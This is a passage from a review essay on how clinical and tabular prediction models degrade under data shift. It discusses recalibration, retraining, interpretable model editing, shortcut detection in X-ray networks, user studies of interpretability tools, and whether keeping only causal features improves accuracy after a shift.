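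- The single-year model learned only from the most recent year.
- The pooled model learned from all years up to that point.
- A cautious method called Maximin guarded against the worst case among all past years.
- Their own method, ADAPT, considered mixtures of past and current weights, discarded those that did badly on current patients, and guarded against the worst of the rest.

They then applied models from earlier years to patients in 2020 at Mass General Brigham and Duke University's health system. The last column gives the average loss after eight years at Mass General Brigham, as a share of how much a newly trained model's AUROC exceeds 0.5.

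| Method | AUROC in 2020, same system | AUROC in 2020, Duke | Loss after eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.881 | 0.800 | 7.7% |
| Pooled | 0.846 | 0.771 | 12.1% |
| Single year | 0.829 | 0.758 | Over 17% |
| Maximin | 0.808 | 0.730 | 5.2% |

All four models are logistic regressions, yet the single-year model lost over three times as much as Maximin. But Maximin was the least accurate model at both health systems. Xiong and colleagues attribute its stability to weights so small that they suppress much of the useful signal.

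### Changes in care and record-keeping

These records can't separate the effect of a model's form from everything else that changed at the same time. Care may improve, as it did with EuroSCORE, and a model can also change the outcomes it predicts. Suppose doctors start giving a new treatment to everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, and the treatment halves the risk of death. Patients with a predicted risk of 30% then die at a rate of 15%, so the model appears to overpredict by a factor of two, although its estimate of their risk without treatment is still right. If the hospital recalibrates the model to predict 15%, these patients fall below the cutoff, lose the treatment, and die at a rate of 30% again. Van Calster and colleagues point out that nobody observes what would have happened without the intervention, so the problem is hard to detect from the records alone.

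Record-keeping changes too. When a risk factor was missing from the UK heart surgery data, Dong and colleagues followed the registry's recommendations and assumed that the patient didn't have it. If hospitals later record risk factors more thoroughly, the predicted risks rise even if the patients are no sicker. The Mass General Brigham records span a change in the national diagnostic coding system. The pooled model's AUROC on 2020 patients was 0.888 when its training data ended in 2019 and 0.824 when they ended in 2015, and the coding change may account for part of the difference.

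A short, readable score can depend on inputs that people measure inconsistently. The Wells score, which estimates the chance of a blood clot in the lung, includes an item for whether another diagnosis is less likely. Doctors' agreement on this item was 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a study of ovarian tumors, the recorded share of patients on hormonal therapy ranged from about 0% to 20% depending on the clinician, partly because some asked more thoroughly and partly because they disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. A model with a fixed weight for hormonal therapy would be applying it to an input that means something different at each hospital.

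Black-box models can base their predictions on how the data were recorded. Van Calster and colleagues describe a deep network that detected hip fractures in x-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. Much of the network's apparent accuracy had come from differences in which patients hospitals scan, how urgently, and on which machines.

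Testing two models on the same patients removes only some of these problems, because a change in one field of the records hurts whichever model relies more on that field. A registry with hundreds of thousands of patients may contain only a few real shifts. Dong and colleagues' test period included about three sharp changes in the mix of patients, which is a small sample for deciding which type of model is more robust to shifts.

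Hospitals may be able to detect some of these changes before the outcomes are known. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in routine use at one large healthcare organization, where nobody retrained them or changed their cutoffs. Calibration often worsened before ranking did. The decline was more closely associated with changes in the timing and availability of data than with changes in the patients. Missing inputs and delayed data gave early warnings, and monitoring them doesn't require an interpretable model.

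### Recalibration and retraining

After a model has drifted, a hospital can recalibrate or retrain it. Recalibration keeps the model and corrects its output, for instance by changing the intercept and slope. Retraining also lets the model learn new relations between inputs and outcome.

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, tested automatic recalibration on 1.74 million operations at Veterans Affairs hospitals. They trained random forests on operations performed in 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then followed the models until 2023. When an algorithm detected worsening calibration, the procedure used a statistical test to choose the mildest correction that would help. It corrected the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

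Recalibration kept the predicted risks accurate for all three outcomes, but it restored the share of correct yes-or-no predictions only for readmission. Recalibration generally doesn't change how patients rank, but it can move their predicted risks across the cutoff for a "yes", which stayed the same. For readmission, the cutoff was a risk of 8.8%. As actual readmissions fell from 9.3% to 7.3%, the original model flagged more and more patients who weren't readmitted. Lowering the predictions removed many of these false alarms, but the model then missed more of the patients who were readmitted than it had at the start.

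A single correction for all patients can also leave the model less accurate for some groups than for others. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell more for Black patients than for white patients. Recalibration improved it for both but did not close the gap.

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared recalibration with retraining, using 1.35 million loans rather than medical records. They trained XGBoost on loans from before 2010 and tracked its performance until 2018 under four policies.

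| Policy | Average AUROC | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 3.5% |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 2.6% |
| Retrain every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 2.5% |
| Retrain once and recalibrate twice | 0.641 | 3.2% |

Recalibration improved the predicted probabilities but, as expected, did not improve ranking. Retraining improved both, and a single well-timed retraining achieved more than half of the gain in ranking. With yearly recalibration, performance also varied more from year to year than with no updating, probably because each correction fitted some of the previous year's noise.

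The gain from retraining may be overstated. Some of it could come from having more data rather than newer data. The simulated lender also updated each year's model with the outcomes of the previous year's loans, without the delay that real lenders face. Hospitals that predict 30-day outcomes face a shorter delay.

### Whether a readable model is easier to update

A hospital can recalibrate a black-box model such as a random forest as easily as an interpretable scoring system, because recalibration uses only the model's predictions and the outcomes.

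A model with a short list of weights has some advantages when it needs a more extensive correction. A hospital can change the weight of one risk factor without changing the others. It can also combine weights from different years or hospitals. ADAPT combines weights in this way and needs only the stored weights from past years, so nobody has to keep or share the old patient records. Two random forests have no matching weights to average. Xiong and colleagues suggest that their method could work on the last layers of a neural network, but they tested it only on logistic models.

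The thesis on the Veterans Affairs models, however, concludes that regressions need more frequent checking and updating than random forests and neural networks do. Models that are simple to update also don't necessarily get updated. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, note that EuroSCORE II appeared about 13 years after the original. The developers of QRISK, a British score for heart disease and stroke, update it every year. Both scores are regressions, so the difference is in how they are maintained. Jenkins and colleagues report that updates typically depend on funding and often happen at arbitrary times.

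A new model can already be out of date when it is first used. If developers use five years of data in which the death rate fell steadily from 4% to 3%, the model will be calibrated to about 3.5%, the rate in the middle of the period. One solution is to update the weights continuously as new patients arrive. But Jenkins and colleagues warn that this makes a model less transparent, and that a patient whose condition hasn't changed may get a different risk estimate from one visit to the next. Doctors who had learned to interpret the old weights would also have to keep learning new ones.

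None of these studies compared how well the same people repaired a readable model and a black box. The claim that readable models are easier to update is plausible for changes to individual weights, but it remains untested.

### Explanations after the data change

Users of a black box often rely on a separate explanation that lists the features behind each prediction. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) examined whether such lists stay accurate when the data change. He applied an isolation forest to card transactions. This model is a collection of random trees that flags a transaction as suspicious if only a few splits separate it from the others. Between 54% and 70% of the features shifted significantly after the training period, but he found no sign of concept shift.

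Ozechi tested an explanation by replacing the values of its five highest-ranked features with typical values from the training period and measuring how much the model's score changed. If the explanation is right, the score should change more than it would if five random features were replaced. It did, and in one comparison the change was about 14 times as large. For the unchanged model, however, the effect of the top five features fell by 9% over the four later periods.

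This fall doesn't necessarily mean that the explanations became wrong, because the model's decisions also came to depend on more features. The number rose from the equivalent of 206 at the start to 222 at the end, so any list of five would have accounted for less.

In a more informative test, Ozechi retrained the model on newer data and checked whether the old model's explanations still described the new model's decisions. The old explanations had 72% to 77% of the effect of fresh ones, and this share didn't fall as more time passed. An organization that updates its model but keeps the old explanations would therefore give people a partly inaccurate account, although a much better one than a random list. The result comes from one dataset, one type of model and one explanation method.

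A scoring system avoids this particular problem because its points are the calculation itself, yet the risk it calculates can still be wrong. In 2011 a surgeon could have traced exactly how EuroSCORE arrived at a patient's predicted risk, but would have needed actual death rates to learn that the prediction was far too high.

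## Whether people find shortcuts by reading a model

Someone who reads a model may be able to spot a shortcut and fix it before anyone uses the model on a patient. The best-known example concerns pneumonia.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate program, which produced readable rules, learned the surprising rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

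The pattern in the data was real, because pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to admit, it might have sent these patients home without the care that kept their death rate low, and using the model would then have caused a concept shift.

The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, although nobody could read them to check. It knew several ways to fix this problem, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatic patients, but it rejected the networks because it didn't know what else they had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned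 that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see the weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to 14,199 patients from the project. The model has 56 graphs, 46 for single features and 10 for pairs. The asthma graph again shows a lower risk, and so do the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care.

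*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains that the 1990s project missed the pattern for chest pain because its program had learned no rule about it. People who read a model can find only the shortcuts that model uses. A short rule list may lack a shortcut that a more accurate model learns from the same data, so reading the list is an unreliable way to audit that model.

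Someone can repair the additive model in one step, by deleting the asthma graph or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't bias the predictions overall. Retraining without the asthma feature, by contrast, could let a correlated feature such as wheezing take over part of its effect. Using a readable model also didn't reduce source accuracy here. The additive model's AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.846 for a random forest.

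### Editing a curve

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, present GAM Changer, a program for editing additive models on screen. The pneumonia model adds up a contribution from each feature:

log odds of death = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each f is a curve, and an editor can change one without changing the others. On a video call, three machine-learning researchers and a physician went through the model with the program. They treated the age curve as follows:

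1. **Read the curve.** Predicted risk rises with age, but it jumps between 86 and 87, and after 100 it plunges to the level of patients about 30 years younger.
2. **Question it.** There are few patients over 100, so the plunge may be noise. People who live that long may also be unusually resilient. Without strong evidence of this, the physicians feared that the model would deny care to people who needed it.
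3. **Edit it.** The team gave the oldest patients the same risk as slightly younger ones, and replaced the jump with a steady rise from 81 to 87.
4. **Check the cost.** The program recalculates accuracy at once. The edit for the oldest patients affected 28 of 5,000 and misclassified two more survivors as deaths, so accuracy fell by 0.0004.
5. **Check who is affected.** The program showed that a disproportionate number of the 28 were women, who live longer on average.
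6. **Record the reason.** The program saves each edit with a note, and anyone can undo it later.

The team then deleted the effect of asthma, which gave asthmatic patients an average risk. It called this edit conservative because the patients' risk without prompt care may be above average. Wang and colleagues don't report how the edit affected accuracy. They write that researchers "suspect" early care explains the pattern, which is more cautious than the wording of the 2015 paper, although Caruana is an author of both.

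A weakness of the check in step 4 is that the 5,000 patients were a random sample of the training data, although the program also accepts held-out data. A bump in a curve caused by overfitting improves accuracy on the training patients, so a test on those patients will exaggerate how much accuracy drops when the bump is removed.

The edits also depend on the editors' values. In a model of sepsis in children, the same team flattened a dip in risk at temperatures of 103 to 104°F. They suspected the dip arose because doctors were waiting to see whether fever medicine worked. They also assigned a high risk to very low blood pressure readings, even though many of these were probably measurement errors, because the physician preferred false alarms to missed cases. Wang and colleagues say they might make the opposite choice for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm.

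Whether a curve needs editing depends on the model's purpose. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) describes the unedited pneumonia model as correct for a health insurer, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to make treatment decisions. The insurer wants to know who will die under existing care, and asthmatic patients are less likely to die under that care.

### Why source data cannot confirm the edit

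Suppose that 5% of asthmatic pneumonia patients at the source hospital die. The original model correctly predicts 5%, and the edited model predicts 11%. The table uses invented numbers to compare the two models under three kinds of care.

| Care for asthmatic patients | Actual risk | Original model is off by | Edited model is off by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to intensive care, as at the source | 5% | 0 points | 6 points |
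| Some delay | 8% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Sent home | 20% | 15 points | 9 points |

The edit helps whenever the actual risk is above 8%, that is, whenever less than half of the protective effect remains. Lin and colleagues derived the same threshold of one half for dropping a curve.

The source data come entirely from the first row, where the edit can only do harm. Testing on new patients from the source doesn't help, because validation and test data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026). Accuracy on the source should fall whether an editor removes a shortcut or a relation that would have held everywhere. The size of the fall is still useful, because it is how much accuracy the hospital will lose if the target turns out to be like the source.

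Even outcome data from the target setting can be misleading, because doctors who act on a prediction can change the outcome. So a hospital would need to compare how patients fare when doctors use each model.

Wang and colleagues therefore treat accuracy on the training and test data as a secondary metric. They planned to follow the edited sepsis model in a large hospital but report no results. Their closest evidence from a target distribution is an anecdote from a data scientist, who told them that smoothing out small bumps and forcing curves to run in one direction had improved accuracy in deployment. Experiments that remove suspect features and then test the model on a real target distribution provide better evidence.

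### Hospital markers in chest X-ray networks

Researchers have also found shortcuts in black-box models, mostly by means other than reading the model. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a model on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

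Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH X-rays. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by hospital would therefore have had an AUC of 0.861 on the combined source data. Networks could easily learn this shortcut, because a network trained to identify the hospital was right more than 99.9% of the time at both.

To test whether networks used the difference, the researchers trained new networks on sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied the share of pneumonia cases that came from each source.

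| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai and NIH | AUROC on the two sources | AUROC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, performance rose on the source data and fell on data from outside it. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the figures in the last column are imprecise, but the gap between source and target in the lower two rows is far too large to be due to chance.

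The outside test revealed the problem, but the researchers could also have found it in the source data. When they scored the original network separately within each hospital, its AUROC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, compared with 0.931 for the two together. This check doesn't require anyone to understand the network, but someone has to suspect that the hospital matters.

Explanations played a smaller part in finding the shortcut. Heat maps for the hospital-recognizing network highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right. Covering the tokens would not have stopped the network from recognizing the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify it with at least 95% confidence.

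Networks could also tell Mount Sinai's emergency scans from its inpatient scans without error. The researchers learned why only when they looked through the images, which people can do whatever type of model they use. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency images had inverted colors and distinctive text, including a label for portable scanners. Rudin's "portable" example comes from this case.

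### COVID-19 detectors

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied networks trained on an even worse mixture of data. As in several published systems, every COVID-19 image came from one collection and every image without COVID-19 came from another, so any difference between the collections perfectly predicted the label. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

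DeGrave and colleagues then used explanations to find out why. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a prediction, often pointed to left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the image. They also trained a second kind of network to make COVID-negative images look COVID-positive, and the reverse. This network often added or removed the same markers.

They confirmed the finding by editing images. Pasting in a marker typical of the COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of disease, and swapping markers changed the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size. The explanations had suggested the markers as the cause after the outside test showed that something was wrong.

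An outside test can also miss a shortcut that works in both the training data and the outside data. COVID-19 patients were positioned differently from the others in both the American and the Spanish data, so a network could use position as a clue. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of disease. Removing known shortcuts may not be enough either. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that COVID-19 networks still relied on differences between data sources after researchers cropped the images to the lungs.

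A simpler model would not have solved this problem. DeGrave and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to 1,024 features extracted by a standard image network, and the regression's shift gap was no smaller. Its weights can't be usefully interpreted because the features have no names. Fitting it directly to pixels would not help, since a given pixel shows different things in different X-rays. The pneumonia team could question the asthma rule because they already knew what "asthma" meant.

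### Data scientists who overlook a visible fault

The people who found the shortcut in the pneumonia case were specialists with plenty of time. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether ordinary data scientists would do as well. They gave 11 people at a large technology company a model that predicts who earns over $50,000, and plots of how it works. Six people had an additive model, and the other five had boosted trees with SHAP, which divides the credit for each prediction among the features.

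The researchers set up six problems and asked a question about each. In one, they changed the recorded age to 38 for 10% of the high earners, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average. Being 38 became a shortcut for predicting high income, and the age plot had a sharp spike at that age.

| Problem | People who noticed, of 11 |
|---|---|
| A model from 1994 may not suit current data | 10 |
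| Twenty errors are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| High earners with a false age of 38 | 4 |
| Two features that record the same thing | 3 |
| Arbitrary groupings of working hours | 3 |
| One job category under three names | 1 |

Only four people noticed the spike, even though the question asked specifically about age and income and any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. One person with the additive model wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. Most people caught a different problem, the model's age, which they could have recognized without looking at a plot.

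Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Those using the additive model read the plots more accurately than those using SHAP and found the task less demanding. For about half of the participants, the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, especially if it was the additive one, so readability did help people sense that something was wrong.

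But few participants wrote down any suspicion about the data or the model, and only 18.3% gave the model a low rating for readiness to deploy. More experienced data scientists were less likely to accept nonsensical plots. A later paper, Kaur et al. (2024), cites several studies in which both practitioners and lay users trusted interpretability tools too much.

People who do notice a pattern may disagree about what to do. Wang and colleagues gave seven data scientists a loan model in which applicants with almost no debt had a lower chance of repaying than those with a little more. Five thought this made sense, because people with no debt may have no experience with loans. Two of the five raised the score anyway, one because a lender shouldn't punish people for having no debt. The study doesn't show whether the seven would have found the pattern unaided, because a list of suggested tasks had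 pointed them to it.

### Visible weights and overpriced apartments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether lay users notice a readable model's mistakes while using it. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some participants also saw the model's weights. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The table shows whether people who saw the weights corrected this mistake less than the others.

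| Experiment | Participants | Design | Corrected less with visible weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled to typical US levels | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates first | No difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | Shorter test | Yes |
| 4, with warning | 403 | Message pointed out the unusual layout | No difference |

The researchers think the numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment. The fourth experiment supports this, because a message about the odd layout removed the disadvantage. In the third, people may have noticed the layout while making their own estimates. But even in these two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected the mistake no more than people who couldn't.

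The experiments cover one simple task, and the participants were not property experts. The mistake also came from an unusual combination of inputs rather than from a spurious proxy. Still, a doctor who uses a scoring system on one patient after another is in a similar position, and a warning that a patient is unusual may help the doctor more than a list of weights.

The weights did help the researchers, who were looking for a way to make the model fail, not trying to estimate prices like the participants. They used the large weight on bathrooms to construct apartments that the model would misprice, which they say would have been harder with a black box.

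### Signals that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations of black boxes reveal a shortcut to people who don't know what to look for. They planted a text tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background in the training images for one class, and kept the networks that relied heavily on the planted signal. Then 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated dog-breed classifiers by how likely they were to recommend each one for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers had told some participants about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

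| What people saw | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Heat maps and concept scores lowered the median rating of the faulty model by a point, to 3, even among people who had received no warning, so they may have raised some doubt. But 3 is the middle of the scale and would be unlikely to stop a deployment. The median fell below 3 only among people who had both a warning and concept scores. Concept scores also require someone to name each concept in advance, so they can't reveal a signal that nobody has thought of.

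Heat maps can also raise false alarms. When a sound network was given images with the tag added, its heat maps still partly highlighted the tag. Their similarity to a map that highlights only the tag ranged from 0.41 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. None of the heat-map methods reliably showed when a network relied on the blurred background.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may be effective for unknown signals. But in many favorable demonstrations, the researchers looked for a signal they had planted themselves. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), explanations located coughs added to speech recordings with an average AUC of 0.92, but a model trained on the clean recordings also gave the cough some importance. The user study in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models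 through Removal and Retraining* (2025) also told participants beforehand that the image models rely on spurious concepts.

Once someone suspects a cue, they can check whether a model relies on it without reading the model. *UNMASK* (2026) describes such a test for text classifiers. For the X-rays, a researcher would compare how often the network predicts pneumonia in patients without the disease when the Mount Sinai token is present and when it is absent. A higher rate with the token suggests that the network relies on it. The test works on source data, but it can't show whether the cue will fail elsewhere.

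### Language models as reviewers

A readable model can be too large for one person to review. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model of hospital readmission with more than 4,000 graphs. At one minute per graph, a doctor would need almost 70 hours to read them all.

Showing the most important graphs first helps, but it can hide shortcuts that affect few patients. If a condition nearly triples the odds of death but only 1% of patients have it, its average contribution to the log odds is about 0.02. Caruana and colleagues suggest combining several measures of importance, including a graph's largest effect on any single patient.

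*Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024) describes how a language model such as GPT-4 can read every graph in an additive model, one at a time, which keeps the text short even with hundreds of features. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to find surprising patterns in the pneumonia model, it suggested that the model may have learned inaccurate patterns for creatinine, a measure of kidney function, because few patients had very high levels. It also pointed to the curve's wide confidence intervals.

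A careful statistician might make the same comment, but explaining the asthma curve requires knowing which patients went straight to intensive care. The pneumonia model is also a weak test for a language model, because the asthma problem may have been described in its training data. A better test would use a new model with planted faults, like the false ages of 38, and would count false alarms as well as faults correctly found.

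*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) comes closer to such a test with a black box. Its method extracts the moments in a recording that explain a classifier's decisions, has several audio-language models describe them, and has another language model pick out the recurring concepts. In tests on datasets with and without spurious correlations, the method reliably uncovered the shortcuts, such as using laughter to detect applause. Nobody has to suspect a shortcut in advance, which addresses the main weakness that Adebayo and colleagues found, but a person still has to decide whether a concept such as laughter is a legitimate clue.

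If this approach also works on medical and financial models, it will weaken the argument for readable models, because reviewers could get a list of suspicious cues from a black box too. It is too early to assume that it will work on them, since *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting spurious correlations as a significant challenge for interpretability methods.

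### Shortcuts that look sensible

Reading a model works best for finding shortcuts when a familiar feature has a surprising effect and the reader knows how the data were produced. It can also expose errors in the records. The heart-rate curve in the pneumonia model had an odd shape, which led Caruana and colleagues to discover that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Heart rates in that range had apparently been recorded as 0, meaning normal.

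A shortcut with a plausible effect is much easier to miss. The same model's curve for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, gives a lower risk to patients who didn't have the test. Caruana and colleagues say doctors probably don't order it for patients who appear healthy. That explanation is reasonable, and they don't list the curve among those that may need repair. But like the point for "test ordered" in the earlier hospital example, this shortcut would stop working at a hospital that tests everyone.

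Testing at another hospital has different blind spots, as a comparison of four shortcuts shows.

| Shortcut | Can a reader find it? | Can a test at another hospital find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma lowers the risk of death | Yes, because the direction is surprising | Only if asthmatic patients get different care there |
| Having no kidney test lowers risk | It is visible but looks sensible | Yes, if that hospital tests everyone |
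| Hospital markers in X-rays | Not from the network's weights | Yes, if the markers differ there |
| Patient position in COVID-19 X-rays | Only with the help of explanations | Not if position is the same clue there |

The asthma shortcut is the strongest case for readable models. Most hospitals presumably treat pneumonia patients with asthma as urgent, so the original model could have passed tests at many of them and become dangerous only when doctors began to rely on it.

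## Whether removing suspect features improves accuracy after a shift

The obvious way to repair a model that relies on a suspect feature is to delete the feature. The broadest evidence on whether this works comes from tests of a stricter rule, keeping only the features that cause the outcome.

### Why causes should carry over

Suppose that the severity of an infection depends on the dose of bacteria a patient received, plus luck, and that the patient's temperature depends on the severity. In suitable units,

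severity = dose + e

temperature = severity + u,

where e and u are independent noise with variance 1. A model that uses only the dose has a mean squared error of 1. A model that also uses the temperature does best by predicting the midpoint between dose and temperature, which cuts the error to 0.5.

Now suppose the target hospital gives patients fever medicine before a nurse takes their temperature, which lowers every reading by m. The dose-only model's error stays the same, while the error of the model with both features becomes 0.5 + m²/4.

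| Temperature lowered by | Error, dose only | Error, dose and temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (as at the source) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 2.75 |

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, set out the general version of this argument. It says that a model using the true effects of the causes has the lowest worst-case error over all possible changes to the features, however large. It needs three assumptions:

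- The data include every direct cause of the outcome.
- The mechanism that turns those causes into the outcome is the same in the source and the target.
- The target differs from the source only through changes to the features.

A model with the lowest worst-case error can still be less accurate than another on the target a hospital faces. In the example, the temperature is worth keeping unless the medicine lowers it by more than 1.41. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, too, the causal features gave the best target accuracy only when the shift was strong.

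Some symptoms may not change after a shift. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skin cancer model that moves between populations with different skin tones. One symptom may look different after the move while another looks the same. A model restricted to causes ignores both, so it loses the stable symptom for no benefit.

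### Causal features on sixteen real tasks

Nastl and Hardt tested the rule on 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks, 14 of them from TableShift. They consulted published research, government sources and a medical practitioner to sort each task's features by their relation to the outcome. In the diabetes task, where source and target differ by race, they sorted the features as follows.

| Group | Criterion | Examples |
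|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost certainly affects diabetes, and the reverse is hard to argue | Education, sex, marital status, former smoking |
| Arguably causal | Also includes features that plausibly affect diabetes, even if diabetes may affect them | Obesity, diet, exercise, alcohol, current smoking |
| Anti-causal | Diabetes almost certainly affects it, and the reverse is hard to argue | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, health insurance |

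Obesity is only arguably causal because insulin treatment can lead to weight gain. The causal group has 4 of the task's 25 features, and the arguably causal group has 17, including those 4.

For each group of features, the researchers trained boosted trees, several kinds of neural network and methods designed for robustness. They tuned each method on source data and tested the best version on target data. The main results cover about 42,000 models.

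Models with all the features had the highest accuracy on both source and target data in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error. Their shift gap was also significantly smaller than the causal models' in seven tasks. The causal models had a clearly smaller gap only for hospital deaths, because there they predicted the more common outcome for everyone. In seven tasks, they did little more than predict the more common outcome.

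Models trained on the arguably causal features did much better than those trained on only the strictly causal ones, and in 15 tasks their shift gap was indistinguishable from that of models trained on all the features. So much of the lost accuracy came from removing features whose causal role was merely uncertain.

The anti-causal features, present in five tasks, are the most surprising case because the theory gives the clearest reason to distrust them. Models using only these features were no more accurate on the source data than always giving the same answer, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly on the target data. Yet adding these features to the causal ones improved target accuracy in all five tasks.

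The researchers were able to run training methods that look for stable relations on eight tasks, and these methods never beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Algorithms that try to discover causes from the data usually found none. For diabetes, two of these algorithms selected only high blood pressure, which the researchers had classed as an effect.

One explanation, from Nastl and Hardt, is that if two settings contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and the outcome depends on the features in the same way, then the best possible classifier for one setting is also the best for the other. A flexible model that uses every feature may come close to that classifier. This explanation assumes covariate shift, but the WhyShift results suggest that large drops in accuracy on tabular data more often come from concept shift.

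The study also includes no linear or additive models. It is evidence about which features to give a model, and only indirectly about whether the model should be readable. But deleting features from a scoring system because they aren't causes follows the same rule, and the results give little reason to expect that doing so would improve accuracy after a shift.

### Two replies

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the assumptions of the causal argument failed in these datasets. They re-examined Nastl and Hardt's plots of concept shift for income, public health insurance and voting, three tasks where the causal and full models differed especially widely. Many of the supposedly causal features, including race and place of birth in the income task, had the largest concept shifts, while many of the non-causal features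 had almost none. A model with all the features could therefore rely on stable signals that the causal model lacked.

Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the experts misjudged the causes or another variable distorted the relation. The insurance task may be a weaker example than the income task because its source and target differ by disability status. It is therefore unsurprising that two of the features they point to, which record disabilities, behave differently.

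They then simulated a case where deletion should work. The outcome is

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a set of other features, and s is 1 in the source. They fitted linear regressions with and without r. When s stayed at 1 in the target, the model with all the features was more accurate, and when s became −1, the causal model was.

They tried only these two values. If x and r are uncorrelated, s plays the same part as Lin and colleagues' transfer coefficient A, so deletion helps whenever s is below 1/2. The relation doesn't have to reverse, but it does have to lose more than half its strength. (The simulation also computes y directly from r, so r would normally count as a cause with an unstable effect. It tests the removal of unstable features more than the removal of non-causal ones.)

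Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, blame hidden confounders, unrecorded variables that affect both the features and the outcome. For example, a state's economic policies may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. If the policies differ between states, the relation between income and food stamps will too, even if income helps determine who receives them.

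In one simulation, the outcome rose with a feature within every setting, but a line fitted to the pooled data sloped downward because a hidden variable differed between settings. Giving the model summary statistics for each setting, such as the feature's average, recovered the upward slope. Adding a feature that was correlated with the hidden variable but had no effect on the outcome improved predictions further, so removing it for not being a cause would have made the model worse.

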